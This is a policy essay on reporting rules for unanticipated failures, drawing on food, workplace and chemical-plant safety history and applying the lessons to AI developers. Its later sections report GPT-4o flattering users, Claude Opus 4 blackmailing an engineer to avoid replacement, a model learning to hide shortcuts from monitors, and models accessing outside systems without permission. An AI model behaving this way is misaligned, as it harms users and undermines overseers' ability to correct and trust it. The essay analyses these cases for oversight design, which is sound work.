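Officials also had a warning, because melamine had already turned up in vegetable protein exported from China, according to LearnChemE, a chemical engineering teaching site. A senior Chinese nutrition official said at the time that he didn't believe human food was at risk. A dairy doing a thorough hazard analysis could have asked whether someone might add melamine to milk, so a management-based rule had at least a chance of catching the fraud. But the dairy would have had to consider that its suppliers might use their knowledge of its tests to cheat.

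The problem eventually came to light because children got sick. Hospitals saw more children with kidney problems, and on September 8, 2008, a local newspaper in Gansu province reported that 14 babies had kidney stones. Kidney stones are very unusual in babies, so people could see that something was wrong without suspecting melamine. Zhao and Lim (2017) describe in *The Unfolding Milk Formula Scandal* how the newspaper linked the cases to a formula brand without naming it. Three days later, officials identified the brand as a cheap one made by the Sanlu Group.

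A duty to report unusual illness could have exposed this failure even if the rule did not specify the cause. But the reports would have come too late for the first children affected, and would have depended on doctors outside the company seeing the victims.

A test that measured protein directly might have prevented much of the harm, because the watered milk would have failed no matter which chemical someone had added to disguise it. A performance standard can therefore expose a trick that nobody anticipated, provided it measures what people care about. Such a standard is harder to set for AI because no laboratory method measures whether a model is pursuing what its developer intended.

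### A factory with top marks

The Peanut Corporation of America shows how information can get lost even when the hazard is familiar and people have already found it. Salmonella in the company's peanut products made nearly 700 people ill in 2008 and 2009, and officials blamed the outbreak for at least nine deaths, according to Medical Xpress' *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (2009). Supermarket News reported that a private auditor, AIB, had rated the company's plants in Georgia and Texas "superior" during 2008. Kellogg, a customer, told Congress that it had relied on AIB's audits of the Georgia plant.

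The Peanut Corporation hired AIB itself, and members of Congress blamed the good marks on this conflict of interest. That is plausible, because auditors in Gujarat became much more honest when plants stopped choosing and paying them. But independence from the company wasn't enough. AIB's president told Food Engineering that Georgia's agriculture department inspected the plant in October 2008, after the first illnesses, and reported only minor violations.

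Both the company and Nestlé knew more than the audit scores suggested. The Food and Drug Administration determined that the company had released products that had tested positive for Salmonella (CIDRAP News, *Company officials silent as lawmakers air Salmonella outbreak*, 2009). Nestlé sent its own auditors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from it (CIDRAP News, *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients*, 2009). One congressman said they found in 2002 that the Georgia plant "was filthy". Nestlé's auditors had good reason to be thorough, because Nestlé would have put the peanuts in its own products.

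Restaurant Business' *Just how reliable are third party inspections* points out that federal law didn't require private laboratories or inspectors to tell the government about the problems they found. Requiring both the laboratories and the manufacturer to report positive results might have alerted the government several months before anyone died, whereas a longer hazard list or a more sensitive test would not have. AI regulators could place a similar duty on the outside evaluators that developers hire, whose contracts may otherwise require them to keep any failures they find confidential.

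Audit scores can also hide problems the auditor found. In August 2010 an auditor gave the cantaloupe grower Jensen Farms 95% and a "superior" rating despite noting several major and minor deficiencies, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*. Anyone who received only the score would not have known about those deficiencies. A regulator that relies on AI audits should therefore ask for all the auditor's findings, including those that didn't affect the score.

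## Evidence from workplace and industrial safety regulation

By 1970, Britain had nine groups of workplace safety laws, with nearly 500 sets of detailed rules under them. A government committee chaired by Lord Robens spent two years examining whether they worked. In *Safety and Health at Work* (Robens and colleagues, 1972), it reported that about 1,000 people a year still died at work and half a million were injured. The committee called apathy the single most important cause, and thought that detailed law made it worse by encouraging people to treat safety as the government's job.

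### What the detailed rules missed

Officials couldn't keep the rules up to date. Britain still had special regulations from 1903 for cutting files by hand, and others for a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more. New regulations took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen. If an AI regulator needed five years to add a field to a template, developers would have replaced their models several times before the field came into use.

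The rules also had little to do with most accidents. In 1966, factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents. Only 50 of these, or 19%, involved a clear breach of a regulation. The inspectors attributed most of the accidents to working habits, untidy sites and human error, so they didn't think more regulations would have helped. A reporting form covering only breaches would have missed about four accidents in five. But falls and untidy sites were familiar dangers, so the survey is better evidence that rules leave things out than that a broader duty would uncover new dangers.

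The history of the rules provides stronger evidence about surprises. Robens and colleagues observed that much of Britain's preventive law followed disasters nobody had foreseen. New controls on medicines came after thalidomide, and new controls on mine tips after the Aberfan disaster, although both would have been useful earlier.

Fixed categories could delay help with a danger that someone had already noticed. Before contractors demolished some empty oil tanks at Dudgeons Wharf in London, the fire brigade visited and decided that the site might legally be a factory, and so the Factory Inspectorate's responsibility. The factory inspector wasn't sure whether the factory rules or the construction rules applied, and asked a superior. Two weeks later, with the question still open, the site exploded. The committee complained that officials had to work out which law covered the tanks when they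 needed to know who understood the danger, though it didn't claim that the legal question caused the explosion. A regulator that assigns AI reports to biological, cyber and loss-of-control teams could lose time in the same way over a report that fits none of them.

Some detailed rules seem to have worked very well, though. Power presses stamp metal into shape, and their operators often lost fingers or hands. After Britain introduced specific regulations for the machines in 1965, reported accidents fell 68%, from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee considered this strong evidence that the regulations worked, but admitted it couldn't prove they caused the drop. It suggested choosing between binding regulations and more flexible codes of practice based partly on whether people can describe the problem precisely and whether it is likely to change. By these criteria, binding regulations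 suit power presses but not unanticipated alignment failures, which people can't describe precisely in advance and which are likely to change.

### Broad duties and "recognised" hazards

Robens and colleagues wanted a single law based on general duties, supported by fewer regulations and more codes of practice. Parliament passed one in 1974, requiring employers to protect their workers' health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable. The US had adopted a narrower general duty in 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized" hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A hazard usually counts as recognised if the employer or its industry knows about it.

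The word "recognized" makes a big difference for unanticipated failures. Under the British wording, an official could argue that a company should have looked harder for a hazard because looking was reasonably practicable, whereas under the American wording the company could reply that nobody knew the hazard existed. An AI law that copied the American wording would exclude unanticipated failures almost by definition, much as California's reference to "foreseeable" risks may do. It would also give developers another reason not to investigate odd results, since an investigation could turn an unknown hazard into a recognised one.

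Neither general duty, by itself, makes a company tell anyone about a hazard before it hurts someone.

It is hard to say how much safer the change made British workplaces. The committee based its case on submissions, visits and the record of the old system, not on a comparison of firms under different rules. The argument for the change also rested partly on a shortage of inspectors. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Safety and Health at Work*, a speaker cited the chief inspector's remark that 638 inspectors had to cover 198,000 factories, or about 310 each. With so few inspectors, firms largely had to regulate themselves. The argument from a shortage of inspectors is much weaker for frontier AI, which has few developers to inspect.

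Later supporters of outcome-based rules faced the same shortage of evidence. In *Regulatory Overload*, Hale, Borys and Adams (2011) argue that regulators should define the results they want wherever possible, instead of telling companies what to do. They think companies manage risks best when they feel the risks are their own, and cite studies of railways and nuclear power in which the volume of rules made them less effective. But they found only limited empirical work on how large, complex sets of safety rules affect companies. They also say it is very difficult to establish whether requiring a formal safety management system changes accident rates.

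### A written programme or a working one

California has provided the most direct test of whether safety paperwork matters. Since 1991 a management-based rule there has required every employer to have an effective injury prevention programme and put it in writing. Among other things, employers must survey the workplace for hazards, correct those they find, investigate injuries and train staff.

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, published the first evaluation of the rule in 2012. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011), a draft of that study, describes the data and methods. The researchers covered manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, but left out construction and farming because the data were poor. They matched inspection records to three sources of injury data: a federal survey of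 mostly larger workplaces, injury reports to the state's workers' compensation system, and the ratings insurers use to adjust a firm's premiums based on its past claims.

The researchers tested whether firms that broke the rule had worse injury records before the inspection, and whether firms improved after inspectors cited them. In both tests, they separated firms that lacked a written programme from firms that had one but weren't carrying out some part of it.

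| What inspectors cited | Injury record before the inspection | Injuries afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No written programme | Slightly better than at other inspected firms | No significant change |
| Failure to carry out a specific part | Worse, especially where the firm hadn't trained staff or investigated accidents | Fell by more than 20% within two years |

Making a firm write a safety programme had no visible effect on injuries, but making it carry out a part it had neglected apparently reduced them. The largest reductions followed citations for poor training.

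Firms with no written programme may have had a better record partly because many of them were very small, and small workplaces tend to report fewer of their injuries. But they had about twice as many violations of other safety rules as firms that inspectors didn't cite. A missing programme was therefore a useful sign of a badly run workplace, even though writing one didn't fix the problem. An AI regulator could likewise treat a half-blank template as a warning sign without assuming that a complete one means the developer is safe.

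The result for working programmes is less solid than it looks in the table. It comes from the federal data, where chance alone would produce an effect that large about 7% of the time. The workers' compensation reports showed no effect, but they had large gaps because the state didn't penalise employers for failing to report. The cited firms also started with worse records than other firms, and a firm that has had an unusually bad year will often improve anyway. However, the pattern was the same whether or not an accident had prompted the inspection, so firms' reactions to accidents can't explain all of it.

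Even if the whole effect is real, it reached few firms. Inspectors cited a specific part of the programme in only about 5% of inspections, so a 20% fall in injuries after those inspections would average about 1% across all inspected workplaces. California also inspected only 8,000 to 10,000 of its more than 700,000 workplaces each year. It isn't surprising that its rate of workplace deaths didn't improve relative to other states after the rule took effect.

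### Why inspectors stopped at the document

Between 1991 and 2007, inspectors in the industries RAND studied issued 9,508 citations for lacking a written programme. They issued 822 for failing to train staff, 701 for not surveying hazards and 492 for not investigating injuries. The gap is probably too large to reflect differences in compliance alone. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Finds I2P2 Works in California, When It's Enforced* (2012), the agency's leaders said that inspectors normally asked to see the document and went no further if the employer had one. John Mendeloff, who led the RAND study, thought this was the main reason the rule's safety effects were "real, but not very large".

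Inspectors can check a document quickly, and they will usually agree on whether it exists. To judge whether training works, they have to talk to enough workers to find out what was learned, and inspectors differed a lot in how much they looked for. Among those with more than 30 inspections, the inspector at the 90th percentile found about three times as many violations of the programme rule per visit as the one at the 10th percentile.

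Firms had little reason to prepare for an inspection, either. The median penalty for having no written programme was $140, and the annual chance of an inspection had fallen by almost half since 1991. Firms inspected for the first time in the 2000s were no more likely to have a written programme than those first inspected in the early 1990s. Compliance improved a lot after the first inspection, so inspections improved compliance more than the rule alone did.

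Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that when inspectors find an unguarded machine, they should ask the managers how their programme allowed it. This lets inspectors check the programme without grading it in the abstract, and because they start with a real failure, the employer can't answer just by producing paperwork. British inspectors do something similar with the risk assessments that employers there must carry out.

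This idea would suit AI regulators. After a surprising failure at one company became public, officials could ask every other developer whether its own search would have found it, and ask to see the logs that the person or program doing the search would have read. A developer with an excellent plan might still be unable to answer. The method can't reveal a failure that nobody has found yet, but it tests the process meant to find such failures, using one that was unanticipated when the plan was written.

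Two studies of voluntary programmes also found that joining mattered less than carrying out the work the programme called for. Pennsylvania gives firms with a certified safety committee of managers and workers a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) found better results at firms that met the requirements than at those that complied poorly, but too few complied to produce an overall effect. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* studied a scheme that ran during the Covid-19 pandemic. Enrolment was weakly and inconsistently linked to injuries, while firms that completed action plans had up to 14% fewer injuries that led to lost working time, excluding Covid-19 cases. Well-run firms are more likely to complete the work, so some of the difference in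 both studies may have existed before the firms joined.

All these studies measured injuries, most of which have familiar causes, so they don't show how often a working process finds a hazard nobody had thought of.

### Searching for hazards in chemical plants

Chemical plants come closer to that question, because a single overlooked combination of events can destroy one. Since 1992, the federal workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), has required plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse how each process could go wrong. Plants can choose from several methods, including fault trees and these:

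- A checklist compares the plant with a list of known problems.
- In a what-if analysis, a team asks questions such as "what if the pump stops?" and works out the consequences.
- A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, goes through the plant piece by piece and applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to things like flow and temperature.

A HAZOP team looking at a pipe that feeds a reactor would ask what could cause no flow, too much flow or backward flow, and what would happen next. The team has to consider backward flow even if it has never occurred at that plant and nobody had thought of it. The prompts are fixed, as in a template, but they list types of deviation rather than known hazards. This may partly avoid the problem in the fault-tree experiment, where people overlooked causes that the diagram left out.

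An AI developer could try the same thing with a training run. A team could list everything that copies of a model can write to, then apply the guideword "as well as" to each item. For a shared storage folder, the team would ask what the copies might write there as well as their results. Messages to one another are a fairly natural answer, even for someone who has never heard of a model doing this. The method still depends on the team's imagination, and it works only for parts of the system that someone has put on the diagram. It would probably be less useful for things like a model's goals, which nobody can draw on a diagram.

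OSHA's rule requires plants to use a method that suits the process, but doesn't rank methods by how many hazards they find. A plant with a simple, well-understood process can therefore reasonably use a checklist, while a frontier AI developer would find it harder to justify relying on a checklist alone.

The rule also covers near misses. A plant must investigate any incident that caused or could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release of a dangerous chemical. The investigation must start within 48 hours, so staff record what happened while they still remember it. But the plant doesn't have to send the report to OSHA, so officials may see it only if they inspect. Someone also has to decide that the incident could have been catastrophic, which is easier for a stuck valve than for a few strange messages in a folder at an AI developer.

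### Disasters too rare to count

Regulators would like to know which of these designs prevents the most disasters, but disasters are so rare that the record says very little. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and a new rule halves the risk. If disasters occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of having none in *t* years is

e^(−rt)

The chance of a decade without a disaster is e^(−1), or 37%, with the old risk and e^(−0.5), or 61%, with the new rule. A decade without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the rule worked, and one disaster wouldn't show that it had failed.

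The National Academies committee that sorted safety rules into four kinds wrote case studies of pipeline and offshore oil regulation in four countries, but didn't try to say which regime was safest. Its *Summary Assessment* concludes that claims about the strengths of different regulatory designs are too often anecdotal.

The committee saw a case for management-based rules where dangers come from interactions between parts of a particular operation, because the regulator may not know about those dangers. That is a reason to expect such rules to help with unanticipated failures, but it does not establish that they have.

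The committee also suggested that regulators and companies collect data on near misses and other warning signs, which are much more common than disasters. Regulators could use these data to check whether a rule was having any effect, and companies could use them to judge their own programmes. But warning signs may not be closely enough related to disasters to support enforceable targets. If a regulator fined AI developers for having more than ten near misses a year, developers would also have a reason to leave some out of their reports. Near-miss reports are more useful if a high number doesn't count against the company that files them.

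### When a safety argument becomes paperwork

After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit a safety case to the regulator, which can reject it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the operator has identified the major dangers of a particular installation and controls them adequately. Part of this approach appears in the EU's code of practice for AI, which requires developers to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable.

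In principle, a safety case exposes gaps better than a form does. An official who reads that a platform is safe because its fire pumps start automatically can ask what happens when someone switches them to manual. But if the people writing a safety case already believe the operation is safe, they may collect support for that belief and stop looking for problems.

In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed the year before, should have identified the fire hazard. An official review found that the people involved had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a documentation exercise. The safety case left many hazards unresolved, and nobody with the authority to object read it closely enough to do so.

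AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A company that has released several models without a disaster may start its next safety case from the belief that the new one is safe too. The Nimrod safety case also had independent advisers who were supposed to check the work, so adding an outside reviewer isn't enough if the reviewer shares the developer's assumption.

BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which live in the Arctic, among the animals a spill might threaten. Reporters and members of Congress found the error after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. Someone had presumably copied the passage from a plan for Alaska, and other oil companies' plans for the Gulf contained the same error. The wildlife section was complete, so it would have passed any check that only looked for missing answers.

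The walruses were obvious to anyone who read the page. Copied text in AI developers' model reports may be harder to spot, but a regulator could look for it by comparing reports from different companies and years. If two developers describe their search for unexpected behaviour in the same words, or one developer repeats last year's description for a very different model, the regulator should ask what the developers actually did.

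### Counting injuries

A duty to report harm avoids some of these problems because employers report an event rather than a plan. Since 2015, OSHA has required employers to report within 24 hours any work injury that causes a hospitalisation, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Before then, they had to report hospitalisations only when a single incident hospitalised at least three workers. The new threshold lets officials learn about a dangerous machine after it seriously injures one person.

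California already required employers to report serious injuries quickly and its own inspectors to investigate them. RAND found that accidents prompted 24% of the state's inspections in 2009, compared with 2% of federal OSHA's. Officials can therefore use reports of harm to decide where to inspect, and inspectors may then discover something the employer didn't mention. But these reports come only after someone has been seriously hurt. Planned inspections, which can find a hazard before it injures anyone, also made up a much smaller share of California's inspections than of federal OSHA's.

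Employers leave many injuries out of the official US figures, and the number they report can change even when the danger doesn't. California's reported injury rate fell sharply after 1992, but Mendeloff and colleagues think a substantial part of the fall probably happened because the state restricted workers' compensation benefits in 1993. The restriction gave workers less to gain from reporting injuries, so the fall may overstate the effect of the new safety programmes.

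Rewarding companies for low injury rates creates a similar problem. A firm whose insurance premiums depend on its claims can save money by preventing injuries, or by handling them so that they don't count. According to the study of the voluntary programme during the pandemic, firms that completed action plans may have become safer, or they may have learned to manage claims more efficiently, so that injuries that would once have led to time off work went into a milder category. A similar programme in Alberta also reported fewer injuries that led to time off work, possibly because firms gave more injured workers lighter duties instead of sending them home.

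An AI regulator should therefore be careful about praising developers that report few incidents, or inspecting them less. A company could get that treatment by classifying incidents leniently. Robens and colleagues gave a related warning in 1972 that factors unconnected with safety could affect the number of reported accidents.

### Texas City

Accurate injury figures can also mislead if they measure the wrong danger. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Faulty instruments showed the wrong level. The liquid overflowed through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people.

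The refinery's recorded injury rate had been improving before the explosion, and investigators found that BP had taken such improvements as a sign that its refineries were operating safely. But an injury rate mostly counts things like falls, cuts and strained backs. A refinery can reduce these with handrails, gloves and reminders while its alarms fail and its pipes corrode, and those failures don't raise the injury rate until they cause an explosion.

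During many earlier start-ups of the same unit, the liquid had risen far higher than it should have, which was better evidence of risk than the injury rate. The refinery hadn't investigated these episodes as near misses. Only a duty to report signs of risk could have covered them, and only if someone at the refinery saw a high liquid level as a warning rather than a normal part of starting the unit.

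AI developers also have figures that are easy to collect and mostly concern everyday problems, such as how often a model gives a harmful answer or how many users complain. A developer could improve all of these figures while its models got better at evading the people who monitor them. The closest equivalent to the tower's earlier start-ups is probably a set of training runs in which something odd happened, nobody was harmed and the team carried on.

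## What AI developers write with and without a form

AI developers have filled in forms about their own systems for years, mostly without any law requiring it. The largest collection of these forms is on Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists share AI models. Uploaders can describe a model in a document called a model card, whose suggested sections include training, intended uses and limitations.

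### What people left blank

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used keywords to check which sections people had completed in the 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

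Uploaders were much more likely to describe how they had built a model than how it might fail. Lack of time doesn't fully explain this, since a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 models in about 40 minutes each. Software seems to have written about 85% of the sections on environmental impact. It can estimate a model's carbon emissions automatically, but someone has to notice a limitation before software can report it.

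By July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, found that the share with a section on risks or limitations had fallen from 17% to 14%. Of the 64,116 cards that had one, 52,983 still contained the template's placeholder text for that information. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had any real content about risk, so counting headings would have overestimated the number more than sixfold.

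The risks people did describe were mostly bias (44%) and technical failings (37%). Under 1% concerned an AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to alignment failure. That low share may be reasonable for this site, where many models are used for simple tasks such as sorting text. More recently, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a licence listed for 73% of about 98,000 models, but a safety risk assessment for under 10%.

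Most of these uploaders have no safety team and face no penalty for a blank section, so a frontier developer with a legal duty would presumably do better. But fields about failure seem to be among the first that people skip when nobody checks.

### From open statements to a checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement, in the authors' own words, about the work's possible effects on society. In 2021 it replaced this with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had wanted both more guidance and more flexibility.

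| | 2020: open statement | 2021: checklist |
|---|---|---|
| What authors had to do | Write a statement, or state that it wasn't applicable | Answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" when asked if they had discussed negative impacts |
| What the discussion should cover | Benefits and harms | Harms |
| Guidance | Little | Examples, including disinformation and surveillance |
| Page limit | Statement didn't count | Discussion counted, but authors got an extra page |
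| Papers with a discussion | About 90% | 32.9% |
| Median length | 138 words | 113 words in the main text |

The 2020 results come from *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), which examined all 1,898 accepted papers. The 2021 results come from *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022), which searched papers for phrases such as "societal impact".

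The fall from 90% to 33% is weak evidence for open questions because the organisers also stopped requiring authors to write anything. They told authors that "no" was an acceptable answer and not a reason to reject a paper. So the comparison mostly shows that people write less when they can tick a box instead. Authors were also not randomly assigned to the two designs, unlike the engineers in Boyd's datasheet study.

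For unanticipated failures, a more useful question is whether the checklist narrowed what authors thought about. Liu and colleagues read 231 of the 2021 discussions and found the same few harms again and again, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. Two of these closely match the organisers' examples, as we would expect from the fault-tree experiment. But they were also well-known problems, and authors had kept returning to familiar topics like privacy and fairness in 2020, when they were answering an open question.

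Another conference, EMNLP, published its authors' completed checklists in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, found that 53% of main-track authors did not answer "yes" when asked whether they had discussed their work's potential risks. Authors were supposed to explain certain "no" answers, but 45% of the explanations were blank or had ten words or fewer. Length is a crude measure, since a theorist might need only a few words to explain why a proof poses no danger. Some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a section that discussed only technical limitations. Jinnath and Zhao also cite earlier research in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, which gives authors a reason to answer "yes".

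A form can at least make people distinguish between having no problems and not discussing them. For limitations, the 2024 NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), uses "NA" to mean that a paper has none and "no" to mean that it has some but doesn't discuss them. An AI developer that had to choose between "we found no unexpected behaviour" and "we didn't look" would make a claim that someone could later check.

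### Frontier developers' reports

Frontier developers write much longer documents but also leave out information readers need. For example, a company might report that its model did badly on a test of biological weapons knowledge without saying whether safeguards made it refuse to answer. To fix this, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and produced a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with a three-page template. Under the standard, developers report which model version they tested, which safeguards were on, how they graded the answers, how well people did on the same test, and what result would have ruled the danger in or out.

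STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a different reporting system, warns that developers may present a high score for completeness as evidence of rigorous testing. The first version of STREAM also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so a developer could meet every criterion without testing for alignment failures. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a stylised report, so their example doesn't show how real companies compare.

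One of STREAM's questions is whether the report describes any notable disagreements about how to interpret the results. This question could still help reveal unexpected problems, because staff can record a disagreement without knowing what is wrong with the model.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies against a fixed list of indicators. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers compiled the first edition in 2023 from public information about ten companies. For the 2024 edition, 14 companies submitted reports, some of which included information they had never published. So a fixed list can get companies to disclose information they hadn't volunteered, at least on the topics listed.

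*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score in the 2025 edition of the index was 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model may do well on questions it has already seen, so readers need this information to judge how far to trust its test scores. Because the index applied the same indicator to every company, readers could see that disclosure was inadequate across the industry.

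### Changes that companies didn't mention

Outsiders can directly check what companies leave out of their accounts of safety framework revisions by comparing the old and new texts. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of a revision would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction.

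Companies had published accounts of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes:

- They clearly identified 140 changes (36%).
- They gave only a partial indication of 134 (34%), for instance by naming the type of commitment involved.
- They didn't mention 118 (30%).

The omission rate is therefore 30%, or 64% if partial mentions count as omissions. Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies left 70% of these changes unmentioned or only partly mentioned, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. It removed the doubling and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

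Zhu designed the coding rules and settled disputed cases alone, and the other coders were all Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study. They agreed well on which commitments had changed, but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Two more Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and put the stricter omission rate at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall pattern seems sound. Zhu doesn't claim that companies meant to hide anything.

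Longer explanations didn't help much. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to omit a smaller share, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. For one revision, Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, which showed all five material changes. Its written summaries failed to identify two of them clearly. California requires companies to justify a material change, and the EU's code of practice requires them to describe how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that companies should also have to list each changed commitment.

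This is good evidence for templates when someone can list the items in advance. Unanticipated failures are harder to assess because there is no earlier document to compare them with.

### A missing answer that outsiders could see

Templates have one advantage that a general duty to report can't match: people outside the company can see when an answer is missing.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to comply with California's law. In it, OpenAI said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing risk tiers for any of them. In September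 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of at least three violations of the law.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. OpenAI had published assessments of these models under the older framework. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, an omission that stood out after that summer's incidents with AI agents.

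Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, the watchdog could make its complaint without inside information, by comparing a list of four promised answers with three published reports. If OpenAI had instead promised to "assess serious risks appropriately", outsiders would have had much less basis for a complaint.

OpenAI wrote these fields itself, and California holds companies to their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A regulator could remove that incentive for a few fields by setting them itself and making them compulsory. But if OpenAI had entered "tier 1" under loss of control, it would have filled the gap, and readers might still have learned nothing more about what its staff had seen.

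### The model that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's update had done well in its planned tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because the test and trial results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

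A required sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem. OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk, so somebody could have included the test in a form in advance. STREAM's question about disagreements might also have worked, even if nobody had thought of sycophancy, because the answer would have put the testers' unease in the report. But the people deciding on the release already knew about it and gave it too little weight, so reporting it would have helped only if a regulator took it more seriously.

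An outcome-based duty might have done no better, because someone would have had to decide that a slightly strange tone was a sign of serious risk even though the numbers looked fine.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails showing that the company planned to replace it with another AI and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of trials even when the emails said that the new model shared its values. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, and found that Claude preferred milder methods, such as pleading with managers, when they were available.

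Anthropic found this behaviour through a broad assessment of the model's alignment before release, not by filling in a required field. The result would have fit in a field for loss of control, but someone first had to devise the scenario. California's later law wouldn't have required an incident report either, since nobody was hurt and the behaviour appeared in a test designed to provoke it.

Anthropic soon ran similar tests on 16 models, including other developers', and found that models other than Claude would also blackmail people. Adding the test to every developer's form would have been fairer to Anthropic. Its openness led to headlines about a blackmailing AI, while companies that hadn't run the test had nothing to disclose. However, a published scenario becomes less useful if models learn to recognise it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which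 found that models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour.

### A penalty applied by accident

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. The penalty taught the model to be less open about shortcuts. Its open discussion of them fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

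To discover this, someone had to compare what the model did with what it wrote. If the only question on a form had been how often the model discussed shortcuts, the answer would have shown a large improvement. Asking whether the developer had penalised the model's reasoning might also have failed, because staff who didn't know about the mistake would honestly have answered "no".

Asking how the developer knew would have been more likely to work, since staff might then have checked the training settings. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest some questions of this kind, such as which worrying behaviours a company monitors and whether it has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors. By contrast, the safety card proposed in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight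 Foundation Models* (2026) has a space for "known failure modes", which helps only after somebody knows about the failure.

### Failures that nobody disclosed

Google and Anthropic chose to publish their findings, and OpenAI explained its mistake after users had seen the flattery. Nobody can count the failures that developers noticed and kept quiet about, or the ones they never noticed, so these cases can't show how often companies volunteer bad news.

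If two groups searched the same training runs separately, a regulator could roughly estimate how many failures both had missed. Suppose a company lists 12 failures and outside evaluators list 10, with 4 on both lists. The evaluators found a third of the company's failures. If they were equally likely to find any other failure, their 10 would be a third of the total, so there would be about 30 failures, 12 of them on neither list. But both groups would tend to notice the same obvious problems, which would make the estimate too low.

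## How reporting rules handled the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that models under test had accessed other organisations' computer systems without permission. The rules for reporting such incidents were very new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California's law came later that year. The developers have published enough to show where information was held up inside their companies, and officials in California and Brussels have had to decide what their rules cover.

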